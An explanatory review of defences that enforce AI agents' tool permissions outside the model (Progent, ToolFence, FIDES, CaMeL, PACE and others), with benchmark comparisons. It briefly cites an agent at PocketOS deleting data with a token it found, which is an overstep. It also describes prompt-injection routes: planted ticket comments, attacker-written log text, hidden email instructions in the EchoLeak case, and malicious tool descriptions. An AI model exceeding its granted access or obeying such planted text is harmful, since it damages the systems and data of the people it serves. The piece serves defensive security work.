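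The assumption that violations are independent is also too optimistic. Many tools fail together during an outage, so violations would cluster in the hours when they do the most damage. An attacker who can write tickets isn't limited to the average rate, because he can reword his text and retry until the model goes outside its scope.

A low error rate also does not limit the damage from a single mistake, whereas narrower permissions would. A deletion like the one at PocketOS is just as destructive when the agent makes such a mistake only once in a million tasks.

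The company can use the model's judgement where an error does little harm. If the assistant declines a permitted restart because it wrongly infers that the import is running, the engineer loses a few minutes and can overrule it. But customers may lose their bills if it wrongly treats a production restart as covered by her approval. It is therefore safe to let a model do less than its permissions allow, but when it judges that a task requires more, the most it should do is send the engineer a request.

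## Enforcing permissions outside the model

If a model that needs wider permissions may only ask for them, other software has to hold those permissions and be able to refuse. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that only software the model cannot alter counts as a limit at all. If the rule is in a prompt, the model that reads untrusted text also has to enforce the rule on itself, so an attack that misleads the model can also disable the rule. A check outside the model gives the same answer whether a call results from an attack, a mistake or an agent pursuing its task too eagerly. The researchers work for Redpanda, a vendor that uses its own version of such a check in production, but the argument doesn't depend on its product.

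Limiting the list of tools does not meet this standard. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common agent frameworks, which let developers choose the available tools but did not authorise each call by default. With such a framework, the invented company could remove the deletion tool from its assistant, but it would have to add its own check to allow a restart in staging and refuse the same restart in production.

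### From proposed call to decision

A policy enforcement point can tell the two restarts apart because it examines a call's arguments before the call reaches the tool. Suppose the assistant proposes restarting billing in staging. In the design that Millstone and colleagues describe, the call goes through roughly these steps:

1. The platform attaches the assistant's identity to the call. The identity doesn't come from the model's arguments, so the model can't claim to be an agent with wider permissions.
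2. A connector translates the call into terms a policy can use. Here these are the operation (restart), the service (billing) and the environment (staging).
3. The software looks up the rules for that agent and operation.
4. It compares the arguments with those rules and checks any outside facts the rules mention, such as the time of day.
5. It allows the call, refuses it or holds it until an authorised person decides. A held call turns into a refusal if no decision arrives in time.

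Rules can refer to outside facts, so an administrator who foresees the problem could set the software to hold any billing restart during the nightly import.

Once the software allows the call, it forwards the request with a credential that the assistant never receives. Withholding the credential matters as much as the rules do. At PocketOS, the agent used a token it had found, so a check on its listed tools could have missed the deletion. The software also receives the result of the call and can remove records or fields before the model reads them. For example, a ticket search could return fault reports without the customers' names.

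If a permission check fails, the tool call should be refused. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) describes an experiment with scopes that researchers wrote for each task. A separate policy program evaluates the requested action and resource, and the call does not go ahead if the program's response is missing or malformed. The agent receives the refusal and can try to recover. One version of the experiment also ties each token to a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

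### Fixed policies and task-scoped limits

Administrators can write a policy once and apply it to every task. Millstone and colleagues divide this work between two parties. The owner of the data or system sets the maximum that any agent may do, and a second policy can narrow that limit for one agent but cannot widen it. In the invented company, the infrastructure team could prohibit all agents from deleting volumes, and the engineers who build the assistant could further limit it to staging but could not restore its permission to delete volumes.

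The researchers tested this design on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two ticketing systems that operations teams use. They ran 3,621 trials with four models and counted a failure when protected data reached the model's prompt, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change succeeded. In the main comparison, the failure rate was 57.6% for agents that had only written instructions and 0.2% for agents whose calls also passed through the enforcement point.

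The share of tasks that agents completed fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. Some of the lost tasks had presumably succeeded only by using protected data, since the share completed both safely and usefully rose by about 22 percentage points in a weighted comparison. The drop therefore includes both false denials and refusals intended by the policy, and a company would want to know how many of each. In four answers, the model also worked out an exact protected value from other information, although the software had kept that value out of the prompt. The evaluation left out production controls on changes, so it offers more evidence about reading tickets than about restarting services.

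A fixed policy also has to be wide enough for every task the agent might receive. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $500 payment limit, which doesn't mean an agent may pay $499 when its user asked it to pay $100. Similarly, a policy that lets the assistant restart anything in staging would let it restart login when the engineer had asked for billing.

Task-scoped authorisation avoids this by deriving permissions for one task and withdrawing them when it ends. Its disadvantage is that every task needs new limits, which a language model writes in most of these systems. An administrator can review and test a fixed policy before anyone relies on it, whereas a policy that a model drafted seconds earlier may go unread. The two can work together, with the fixed policy as an outer limit on what the model drafts. It is also disputed whether anyone can write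 an adequate scope before the work begins.

### Progent's rules

Progent, a system from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, combines both kinds of policy. Each rule has an effect (allow or forbid), a tool, conditions on the tool's arguments, and a fallback that applies when the software blocks a call. A policy for the billing restart might look like this, without the fallbacks:

```
allow  search_runbooks
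allow  read_metrics     when service == "billing"
allow  restart_service  when service == "billing" and environment == "staging"
forbid delete_volume
```

Suppose the assistant calls the restart tool with the arguments billing and staging. Progent collects the rules for that tool and checks any forbid rules first. There are none, and both conditions of the allow rule hold, so the call goes ahead. If the assistant names production instead of staging, the second condition fails and Progent blocks the call, as it does any call that no rule allows. By default it returns an error that gives the reason and repeats the user's task, so the assistant can try another approach. A rule can instead stop the assistant or refer the call to the user.

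Progent would block deletion even without the rule against it, but the rule becomes useful if somebody later adds a careless rule that allows every tool, because forbid rules take precedence. The policy's more serious gap is that it doesn't limit the number of restarts, because Progent's conditions apply to the arguments of a single call.

A language model drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. The model can propose changes to the policy as the agent works. Shi and colleagues describe an agent whose user asks it to carry out a to-do list in an email. The list requires a post on Slack, but the agent learns this only when it opens the email. The email could also contain an attacker's instructions, which might mislead the model when it updates the policy.

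Progent therefore checks each proposed policy P′ against the existing policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the software applies the change automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together, makes this comparison, so no language model has a say in it. Anything that widens the policy needs approval. Limiting the assistant to metrics from the last hour would take effect at once, while adding production restarts would have to wait. In the researchers' tests, only 6% of changes widened the policy.

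*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that malicious text in a tool's output could lead the update process to relax those policies. The solver addresses the second objection if whoever approves the changes rejects the bad ones. It doesn't address the first, because it only ensures that later policies are no wider than the model's initial draft, even if that draft allows restarts in both environments.

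### Testing on AgentDojo

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, Slack, travel booking and office work. Each test pairs an ordinary user task with an attacker's goal, and the attacker's instructions appear in something a tool returns, such as an email. Software then checks the final state to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. None of the four settings involves infrastructure operations.

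In tests by Progent's developers, attacks on a GPT-4o agent succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, while task completion stayed about the same. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only 6.8% of the time without a defence and 0.5% with Progent. They also tested GPT-4o on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), where Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions close to those of legitimate ones.

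The 1.0% result does not test the guarantee about widening policies, because the researchers had Progent approve every such change automatically. This worst case represents a user who accepts whatever the system proposes. With the first policy fixed for the whole task, the attack rate was 2.5%, so most of the protection came from the policy the model drafted before it saw any untrusted text. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every later expansion.

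### Narrower scopes and signed values

MiniScope limits agents using the OAuth scopes that services already offer. Some scopes contain others. For example, permission to manage files usually includes permission to read them. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope orders scopes by what they contain, then uses an optimisation method with a cost model to choose among the remaining options.

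Suppose the invented company's control system offered only two scopes, one covering every service in staging and the other covering billing in every environment. Either would permit the approved restart, and neither contains the other, so least privilege alone doesn't determine which to grant. If the optimiser penalises production access heavily, it will select the staging scope. The assistant would still be able to restart the login service in staging, because the optimiser can only select from the scopes that exist.

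Sharma and colleagues want to replace such scopes. In their system, PAuth, the user signs the task text, and every server involved receives a copy. Without the agent's involvement, a language model on each server translates the text into a short program in a restricted language, and ordinary software then extracts the one call that the server should expect, including how to calculate each argument.

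In their main example, a user wants to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account if the balance exceeds $1,000. Citi's server returns a digitally signed balance of $1,200. When the agent asks Chase to transfer $300 to the card, Chase verifies Citi's signature, checks that the balance exceeds $1,000, divides it by four and accepts the transfer. If the agent requested $301, or $300 to a different account, Chase would ask the user. The invented company could use the same method for a request to double the copies of its billing service. The metrics server would sign the current number, and the server that scales services would double it to get the only value it should accept.

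The researchers built their own benchmark on top of AgentDojo. PAuth let all 100 legitimate tasks through without extra approval. The researchers also altered 634 calls by changing a value, substituting a tool or skipping a condition, and PAuth referred all of them to the user. These results are good evidence that the comparison works when the expected call is clear.

PAuth assumes that the user's request is clear and treats ambiguous requests as a separate problem. If an engineer types "fix billing", no server can derive a call from it. If an argument to a call depends on a model's reading of a file, PAuth has to ask the user, unless the agent works out the value first and the user signs a revised task. Each server also has to run a language model and see the full text of the task, which is a lot to expect of a third party that only supplies metrics.

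### How ToolFence writes and applies its limits

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) can accept some values that the user never typed, and it doesn't need the servers' cooperation. It starts with a list of company-reviewed tools that records what kind of effect each tool has and which arguments are sensitive. An isolated model call then receives only the user's request and this list. The call excludes retrieved documents and outside suppliers' descriptions of their tools, so an attacker can't use them to influence the limits.

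The model writes a set of capabilities, each permitting a particular use of one tool. Software replaces the model's proposed labels for the tool's effect with those from the reviewed list, so the model can't pass off a deletion as a read. Every argument falls under one of three rules. It must match a value in the user's request or a trusted company record, it must come from a particular field in a particular tool's output, or the agent may choose it freely because it isn't sensitive. The second rule resembles a trust label because it depends on where a value came from.

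For the billing restart, the capability would be:

| Part | Limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Restart a service | Reviewed tool list |
| Service | Billing | Engineer's request |
| Environment | Staging | Engineer's request |
| Number of uses | 1 | Limit written for the task |

A monitor that uses no language model applies these limits to every proposed call. It checks that a capability exists for the tool, that the arguments satisfy their rules, that the task has reached the right stage and that at least one use remains. Li and colleagues model these conditions as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as steps occur. A call can proceed only when the tokens it needs are present. Data from tools can supply a value that an existing capability requires, but can't create a new capability.

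The monitor reserves the use before it sends the call, so two simultaneous requests can't both claim it. If the restart succeeds, the use is consumed. If the service controls confirm that no restart occurred, the monitor restores the use. If the connection drops and the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved until someone determines what happened. An operations team would want restarts to work this way, and it closes the gap in the Progent policy because the monitor would refuse a second restart.

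If billing needs a second copy after the restart, the monitor refuses the scaling call because no capability covers it. The monitor may then pass a proposal to a reviewer, another isolated model call, which compares the proposal with the original request. If the reviewer approves the step as necessary, the software issues a new capability, and the agent must propose the call again and pass the same checks. ToolFence can also store the general form of an approved capability, without its values, so that later tasks need fewer reviews.

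A reviewer that applied the engineer's approval strictly would refuse to scale billing, but a less strict one might allow it if scaling would help get billing working. The monitor applies limits reliably, but a model still determines how far some of them extend.

### What the ToolFence tests show

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with four agent models and used GPT-4.1-mini to write and review the limits. The table gives their results for Qwen3-max. Task completion was measured without attacks.

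| Benchmark | Where the attack comes from | Attack success, without → with | Task completion, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool results | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| ASB | Tool results and stored memory | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Records spread over a long task | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

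On AgentDojo, attack success also fell to zero for the other three models. With Llama-3.3-70B, it fell from 15.5%, while task completion fell from 59.8% to 57.5%. In a sample of 200 AgentDojo runs with Qwen3-max, the average time rose from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. An engineer waiting for a restart would hardly notice the extra four seconds, though long tasks with many reviews could take much longer. These figures come from ToolFence's own developers, who did not compare it with Progent or PAuth, so the three systems' results can't be ranked.

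AgentDojo is also a weak test of systems that check arguments. Li and colleagues sorted its 629 pairs of tasks and attacks by the tools they require. In 524 of them, or 83%, the attack needs a tool that the user's task doesn't, so a suitable list of permitted tools could stop it. Only 85 pairs have an attack that uses the same tools as the task with different arguments, such as a new recipient for a payment. The billing restart resembles those 85, because the most likely mistake is to use the right tool in the wrong environment.

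In tests with Llama-3.3-70B on ASB, removing the rules on arguments raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the reviewer barely changed attack success, but it reduced the share of tasks completed during attacks from 44.3% to 35.8%. An agent with no defence completed 40.1%, so the limits that a model wrote once, at the start, blocked enough legitimate work to make the agent less useful than an undefended one. This is the study's clearest measurement of false denials.

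In a separate test, ToolFence accepted all 227 legitimate proposals and only five of 285 unauthorised ones. This is not enough to support Li and colleagues' broad conclusion that the extra security doesn't cause legitimate work to be refused, because they added matched legitimate proposals to the sample themselves, along with attacks that the stage and usage checks are designed to catch. In all five failures, the user's own request described the attacker's account as belonging to a new landlord, and a limit copied from a request can't be more reliable than the request.

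The attacks in AgentLAB target the reasons for granting a permission. They spread their instructions over several records so that a harmful step looks necessary for the job, and the reviewer may then approve too broad a capability. The attacks still succeeded 38.3% of the time against Llama-3.3-70B. In the invented company, an attacker could plant a series of tickets that each blame billing's problems on a full storage volume. The monitor would block deletion of the volume until the reviewer became convinced that it was part of the repair. A fixed policy that forbids deletion regardless of the task would still block it.

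### Hiding risky tools until they are needed

The systems described so far judge a call after the model has proposed it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) describes a method that instead restricts which calls the model can propose. Every tool has a risk level, and a tool that can change something also has a required fact that a trusted step must establish first. For example, an email tool might require a confirmed recipient. The software leaves a risky tool off the agent's list of callable tools until the required fact is on record.

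The software also plans a route from the current state to the goal and offers only the tools for the next step. It chooses the route with the lowest score:

score = Σ cost + λ Σ risk,

where each tool costs 1, the risk is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk tool and 4 for a high-risk tool, and the company sets λ. If λ is 2, a low-risk tool adds 1 to the score and a high-risk tool adds 9, so the software will accept a much longer route to avoid a dangerous shortcut.

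The two researchers built their own benchmark and first ran it with a simulated agent that obeyed every malicious instruction it could. With all tools visible, every attack succeeded. An existing method that showed only the tools needed next, without considering risk, reduced the success rate to 25%, and the new method reduced it to zero. False denials depended heavily on λ. The software failed half of the tasks that needed an authorised risky action when λ was 0.5, and none of them when λ was 2.

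They then tested seven real models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier. Each made the harmful call in exactly 25% of trials under the older method and in none under the new one, and all completed the tasks that needed authorisation. These identical results suggest that the models had little influence on the outcome. Where the platform allowed it, the researchers forced each model to pick a tool from a list that the software had already cut down to the next step. The experiment therefore tests the list, and shows that a model can't call a tool the software has withheld. The new method used about 17% more tokens per task on average, partly because of the extra authorisation steps.

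The protection depends on the reliability of the facts that unlock the tools. In the benchmark, reading a file establishes approval to delete it. The researchers assume that this approval comes from verified information or the user, never from the file's text, but the invented company should not treat opening a runbook page as permission to delete anything. It would be better to require an engineer's recorded approval. Hiding a tool until it is unlocked also doesn't limit how the agent uses it afterwards. Once the restart tool appears for the job in staging, only a check on the arguments can prevent a restart in production.

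### Tools that resist argument checks

Argument checks work well when a tool has a few arguments with clear meanings. A shell, however, takes a single argument that can contain almost any command, such as one that reads a log, restarts a service or sends a web request that deletes a volume. A rule that permits certain commands is hard to make safe, because a permitted program may run others and a harmless-looking script may contain anything.

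*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which tries to limit a coding agent that has a shell as well as separate tools for reading, writing and editing files. Before the agent sees any repository text, the host program uses a prediction of what the task will require to set an upper limit on the agent's authority. Any sub-agents receive permissions within that limit. Software then intercepts each call and can block it. The part that handles shell commands recognises common programs for reading and searching files, so the agent can still use those through the shell.

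Setting the limit before the agent reads the repository protects the limit from instructions hidden there, but some commands are still hard to classify. For example, if the task requires running the project's own tests, the software has to allow a program whose effects depend on code the agent may have just edited. Refusing all unfamiliar commands would be safer, but it would also prevent much of the work people want coding agents to do.

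The invented company has less need for a shell because its assistant performs a small number of known operations. It can leave out the shell and offer a restart tool that accepts only a service and an environment. If engineers later want the assistant to run diagnostic scripts, the company can run them on a separate machine with no production credentials and no network route to the service controls. The assistant could still write a command to delete a volume, but the machine could not carry it out.

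## Letting the source of information decide what is allowed

Two identical tool calls can require different permission decisions. Suppose the invented company's fixed policy lets the assistant restart any service in staging. On Monday, an engineer types "restart billing in staging", and the assistant proposes that restart. On Tuesday, she asks it to restart whichever staging service a ticket identifies as the cause of some failed tests. The assistant proposes the same restart because someone outside the company wrote a comment saying billing was the cause. A check based only on the call has to allow both restarts or refuse both. But on Tuesday an outsider chose the service, and could just as easily have named login.

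A control can tell the two calls apart only if it can check where each value came from. ToolFence and PAuth use this information for some arguments. Information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s, uses it for all the data a program handles. Software attaches a trust label to each piece of data, carries the label along as the data is used, and checks the labels before any consequential action.

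Knowing where information came from matters most when the task needs the tool. In an example from *APEX* (2026), planted text leads an agent to copy an email to someone the user never named and to include bank account numbers the user did not ask to send. Tool permissions alone would not stop this because the agent is allowed to send email. APEX refuses the email before any data leaves because the added recipient and account numbers don't come from the user's request.

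### How trust labels work

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a simple version with two labels, trusted and untrusted. Software labels data when a tool reads it. A search of a corporate database might return trusted data, for example, while a search of the public web returns untrusted data. A value computed from several inputs inherits the lowest trust among them:

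trust(result) = min(trust(input 1), …, trust(input *n*)),

where untrusted ranks below trusted. Each tool has a policy that states which parts of a call must be trusted. For a tool that sends messages, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring trust for the recipient and for the decision to send, but not for the text of the message. A similar policy for restarts would separate Monday's call from Tuesday's.

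| Part of the call | Must it be trusted? | Monday's source | Tuesday's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to restart | Yes | Engineer: trusted | Outsider's comment: untrusted |
| Service: billing | Yes | Engineer: trusted | Outsider's comment: untrusted |
| Environment: staging | Yes | Engineer: trusted | Engineer: trusted |
| Note for the restart log | No | Engineer: trusted | Outsider's comment: untrusted |
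| Result | | Allowed | Refused |

Tuesday's refusal depends only on the source, so the software would also refuse if the outsider were right about billing.

Labels can also protect secrets by listing the people who may read each piece of data. A result keeps only the readers that all its inputs share. If the engineer and the security team may read one report, and the engineer and the support team may read another, only the engineer may read a summary of both, so a tool may send the summary only to her.

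Language models make labels harder to use. In an ordinary program, software can follow a value from one variable to the next, but a model reads its whole prompt at once. Nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced its output, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. Once the assistant has read the outsider's comment, every call it proposes is untrusted, including a restart of the service that the engineer herself named.

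When Costa and colleagues added labels and policies to an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, the share of banking tasks it completed on the AgentDojo benchmark fell from 98.8% to 37.5%. The share of Slack tasks it completed fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

### Planning without reading untrusted text

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, avoids much of this problem by using two models. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a privileged model receives the user's request and writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and returns values in a fixed format. Each value carries a record of its origin and permitted readers, and every tool call must pass a policy check. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) explains that the quarantined model in this kind of design has no tools, and that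 the planner fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted content.

Suppose the engineer asks the assistant to restart billing in staging and then send her team a summary of related tickets. The privileged model writes a plan to restart billing, search the tickets, have the quarantined model summarise them and send the result. A malicious comment in a ticket could make the summary misleading, but it couldn't add a second restart or change "billing" to "login", because the plan already specifies those details.

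The disadvantage is that the plan can't change in response to what the tools return, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. A fixed plan suits a summary, but an engineer diagnosing an outage often can't choose the third step until she has seen the result of the second.

Costa and colleagues' FIDES system lets the planner adapt but limits what it can do afterwards. When a tool returns data that would lower the trust of the planner's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or ask an isolated model to extract something from it into a new variable. It can also open the variable, but then everything it does afterwards carries the lower trust.

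The planner can also ask the isolated model for an answer of a restricted type, such as yes or no. If it asks whether a ticket reports a billing failure in staging, an outsider who wrote the ticket controls only that answer. The outsider might cause an unnecessary restart of billing but could not name another service or insert new instructions, so a policy could allow this risk. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so their results don't show how well it works.

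The next table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

After correcting the benchmark's verdicts by hand, Costa and colleagues found that no attack succeeded against FIDES with policies on. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, so hiding the data stopped most attacks, but the policy checks were needed to stop the rest.

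FIDES completed only about half of the banking and Slack tasks, partly because of model errors. GPT-4o often confused variable names or opened data it didn't need, and switching to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 raised completion of travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Other tasks failed because the policy blocks them by design. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. Under the same policy, an operations assistant could follow a runbook only if the company labelled it trusted.

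### Comparing the agent's actions with the request

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes AuthGraph, a system that lets the agent read untrusted text and checks afterwards whether its calls match the user's request. AuthGraph builds two graphs. A planning model that is given only the request and the list of tools produces the authorisation graph, which sets out the expected sequence of tools and the permitted source of each sensitive argument. The other graph records what the agent did and where its values appeared to come from. The model that builds this second graph reads the attacker's text and may be misled, so the final check searches the tools' original output instead of relying on the origin recorded in the graph.

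In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. An attacker has planted the flight code EVIL-123 in a hotel listing, and the agent tries to book that flight. The agent has chosen the right tool, and the code may be in the right format. But the authorisation graph requires the flight code to come from the flight search results, and EVIL-123 isn't in them, so the software blocks the booking. The invented company could similarly require service names to come from the engineer's request or its own monitoring system.

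| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with AuthGraph | Tasks completed, without → with AuthGraph |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 40% → 1% | 79% → 76% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 17% → 1% | 73% → 69% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen-2.5-70B | 15% → 2% | 69% → 63% |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-r1-70B | 31% → 3% | 65% → 62% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 39% → 2% | 53% → 51% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 52% → 2% | 50% → 37% |

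When Wang and colleagues removed only the check on where arguments came from, attack success on AgentDojo with GPT-4o rose from 1% to 18%. The checks on tool names were still active, so this is good evidence that checking provenance catches attacks that a list of expected tools misses. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, has open-ended tasks that are closer to diagnosing a fault.

AuthGraph loses fewer tasks than FIDES but offers a weaker guarantee. A model decides whether an unexpected call is a legitimate extra step, and also judges some argument sources when an exact text search finds nothing. Wang and colleagues' claim that an attacker cannot influence the authorisation graph is true only of the original version. If the task depends on text the agent finds while working, the planning model reads that text and adds steps. Software limits those steps to tools listed in the original plan, but an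 attacker's text may still influence how the agent uses them.

### Combining provenance with permissions

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies two checks immediately before each tool runs. A path check traces the data behind the call. If untrusted or secret data could reach an unsafe effect, the software must break the connection, usually by blocking the call. A permission check compares the call's effects with permissions that software derives from the user's authenticated request. Those permissions limit the purpose, target, arguments, budget and time, and nothing the model writes can widen them.

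For Tuesday's restart, the path check would find a route from the outsider's comment to the restart. The permission check would test whether the engineer's request covers restarting billing. Her request could be read as covering it, since she asked to restart whichever service the ticket identified as the cause. The two checks might therefore give different results.

In the tested version of PACE, the permission check can sometimes override the path check and restore a call that the path check blocked. The researchers' guarantee that untrusted data cannot reach an unsafe effect applies to a stricter, untested version. With the tested version, the success rate of the most effective attack type on AgentDojo fell from 48.0% to zero with Qwen-3.8-27B, from 99.8% to 5.1% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 100% to 8.1% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Across the full benchmarks, PACE reduced task completion by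 less than three percentage points.

The researchers also switched the checks on and off in 1,167 cases with the Qwen model. The table gives percentages for two of the benchmarks.

| Active checks | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 66.7 |
| Path check | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Permission check | 0.0 | 64.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 |
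| Full system | 0.0 | 67.2 | 0.0 | 33.3 |

These results are evidence against relying on provenance alone. The path check stopped every attack but also nearly all the useful work. The permission check was almost as secure and allowed far more tasks to be completed. However, the permission check also uses the origin of arguments, so the experiment doesn't compare provenance with permissions that ignore it.

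In this set, the full system also completed only half as many AgentDyn tasks as the undefended agent, although it lost less than three points on the whole benchmark. The set had a different mix of tasks, so the drop a company sees could depend heavily on what it asks its assistant to do.

Li and colleagues also ran a search that adapted its attacks to PACE's responses. It succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without a defence and on none with PACE. With so few targets, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%.

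### Results that do not agree

Researchers get very different results when they test each other's systems. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks. When Wang and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-4o, it completed 53% of AgentDojo tasks and took 49 seconds per task, compared with 79% and five seconds for an undefended agent. It completed none of the AgentDyn tasks. Wang and colleagues found no successful attacks on CaMeL, but in PACE's tests the attack success rate on AgentDojo reached 36% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

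The results for FIDES conflict too. On WASP, a benchmark that uses simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit, PACE's developers found that between 24% and 40% of attacks succeeded against FIDES, depending on the model. Kolluri and colleagues tested PRUDENTIA, a planner they built on FIDES, and found that no attack succeeded with any of their four models.

Scoring may explain some of the difference. Costa and colleagues found that AgentDojo sometimes counts an attack as successful even though a policy blocked the tool call. The set-up probably matters too. For WASP, Kolluri and colleagues hid everything that users had posted and left the sites' own buttons visible. A developer setting up a competitor's system may label the data less carefully or write worse policies, so its figures for that system are unreliable, while those for its own system are likely a best case.

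### Why operations are a hard case

A system can summarise untrusted email without letting the email influence its next step. This is harder for an operations assistant, which reads tickets, logs and alerts to decide what to do. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. Finding out which service has failed is data-dependent, whereas restarting a named service is not. In AgentDojo, 5% of office tasks are data-dependent, compared with over 40% of banking and Slack tasks.

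Outsiders write tickets, and they also supply some of the text in logs. When someone requests a web page, the server usually records the requested address and the browser name sent with the request, and the sender can choose both freely. An alert may then quote this text from the log.

Research on manipulated telemetry (the metrics, logs and other records that systems produce about themselves) has shown how an attacker can mislead an AI assistant through a company's own logs. The attacker causes errors so that the logs record text they have written. An assistant investigating the errors may accept the false explanation in that text and apply the harmful fix it suggests. The attacker doesn't need an account with the company, only a service they can reach.

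Systems for operations and security often assume that this data is reliable. *PocketAgents* (2026), for example, describes agents that investigate suspicious network activity. It treats the source of the monitoring data as trusted and the model as untrusted, although it also names compromised logs as a concern. The invented company could have its software sign each log entry, but a signature would identify only the program that wrote the entry, not who chose its words.

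It would be safer to label each field separately. The time, service name and error code come from the company's own software, so the company could label them trusted and label requested addresses and error text untrusted. On Tuesday, the assistant could query the monitoring system to find which staging service had stopped responding. If the system returned billing, the service name would have a trusted source, and the software could allow a restart without relying on the comment.

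Letting the source decide what is allowed works less well for measurements. An attacker who floods a billing service with requests can raise its traffic reading without planting any text. The reading would be accurate and correctly labeled, but it could still lead the assistant to add unneeded copies of the service.

A system that only reads data also needs these controls. In 2025, security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. An attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, the instructions could lead the model to put confidential data into a web address in its answer. The software could then contact that address without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

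A label listing permitted readers could have blocked this kind of leak, because an outside website isn't one of them. But the software would have had to check the answer as well as the tool calls. By default, FIDES treats answers to the user as harmless, though Costa and colleagues note that developers can apply policies to them too. PACE checks the final answer the same way it checks a tool call. Such leaks are common among known attacks. Christodorescu and colleagues found insecure information flow in most of the 11 real attacks on agents they studied.

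Untrusted text can also reach a tool through a person. Tallam and Miller warn that a summary may repeat an instruction hidden in a document, and the user may then act on it. If the assistant's summary recommends restarting the login service and the engineer types "restart login", the software will label the service name as trusted, with no record that the recommendation came from an outsider's comment.

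### When labels spread

The most common complaint about information-flow control is that untrusted labels spread until the agent can do very little. *ATrust* (2026) argues that defences with a fixed boundary between trusted and untrusted data discard observations that long tasks need, and proposes widening the boundary as the task requires. With GPT-4o-mini, this approach reduced attack success from 50.2% to 3.6% and lowered normal task completion by only 1.7%.

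Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison exaggerates how much protection limits an agent. It compares a protected agent that gets no human help with an undefended one that may do anything, whereas many real agents ask for approval before each consequential action. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that each agent could finish without any approval. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3%. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%, because the agent had to ask only when a call broke the policy. FIDES finished 50.1% and PRUDENTIA 59.1%.

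PRUDENTIA does better because its planner knows the policies and can avoid opening data unnecessarily. It can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data, which changes the label to trusted. In Kolluri and colleagues' example, endorsing an email with a ten-item to-do list takes one decision, whereas approving each action would take ten. But if the engineer endorses a long ticket after skimming it, any malicious line she missed becomes trusted too.

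A simpler option is to track the whole session instead of labelling every value. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* describes a monitor that withdraws certain tools when the agent reads untrusted content and restores them after trusted input or in a new session. The invented company could withdraw the restart tool whenever the assistant opens a ticket, but the engineer would then have to give a fresh instruction after each diagnosis to get it back.

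### Missing labels and mistaken sources

All these systems need someone to decide which sources to trust. Costa and colleagues assume that labels already exist or that software can infer them. For AgentDojo, they labelled a field untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This gave them a clear test, but a real company can't rely on it because it doesn't know which fields future attacks will use.

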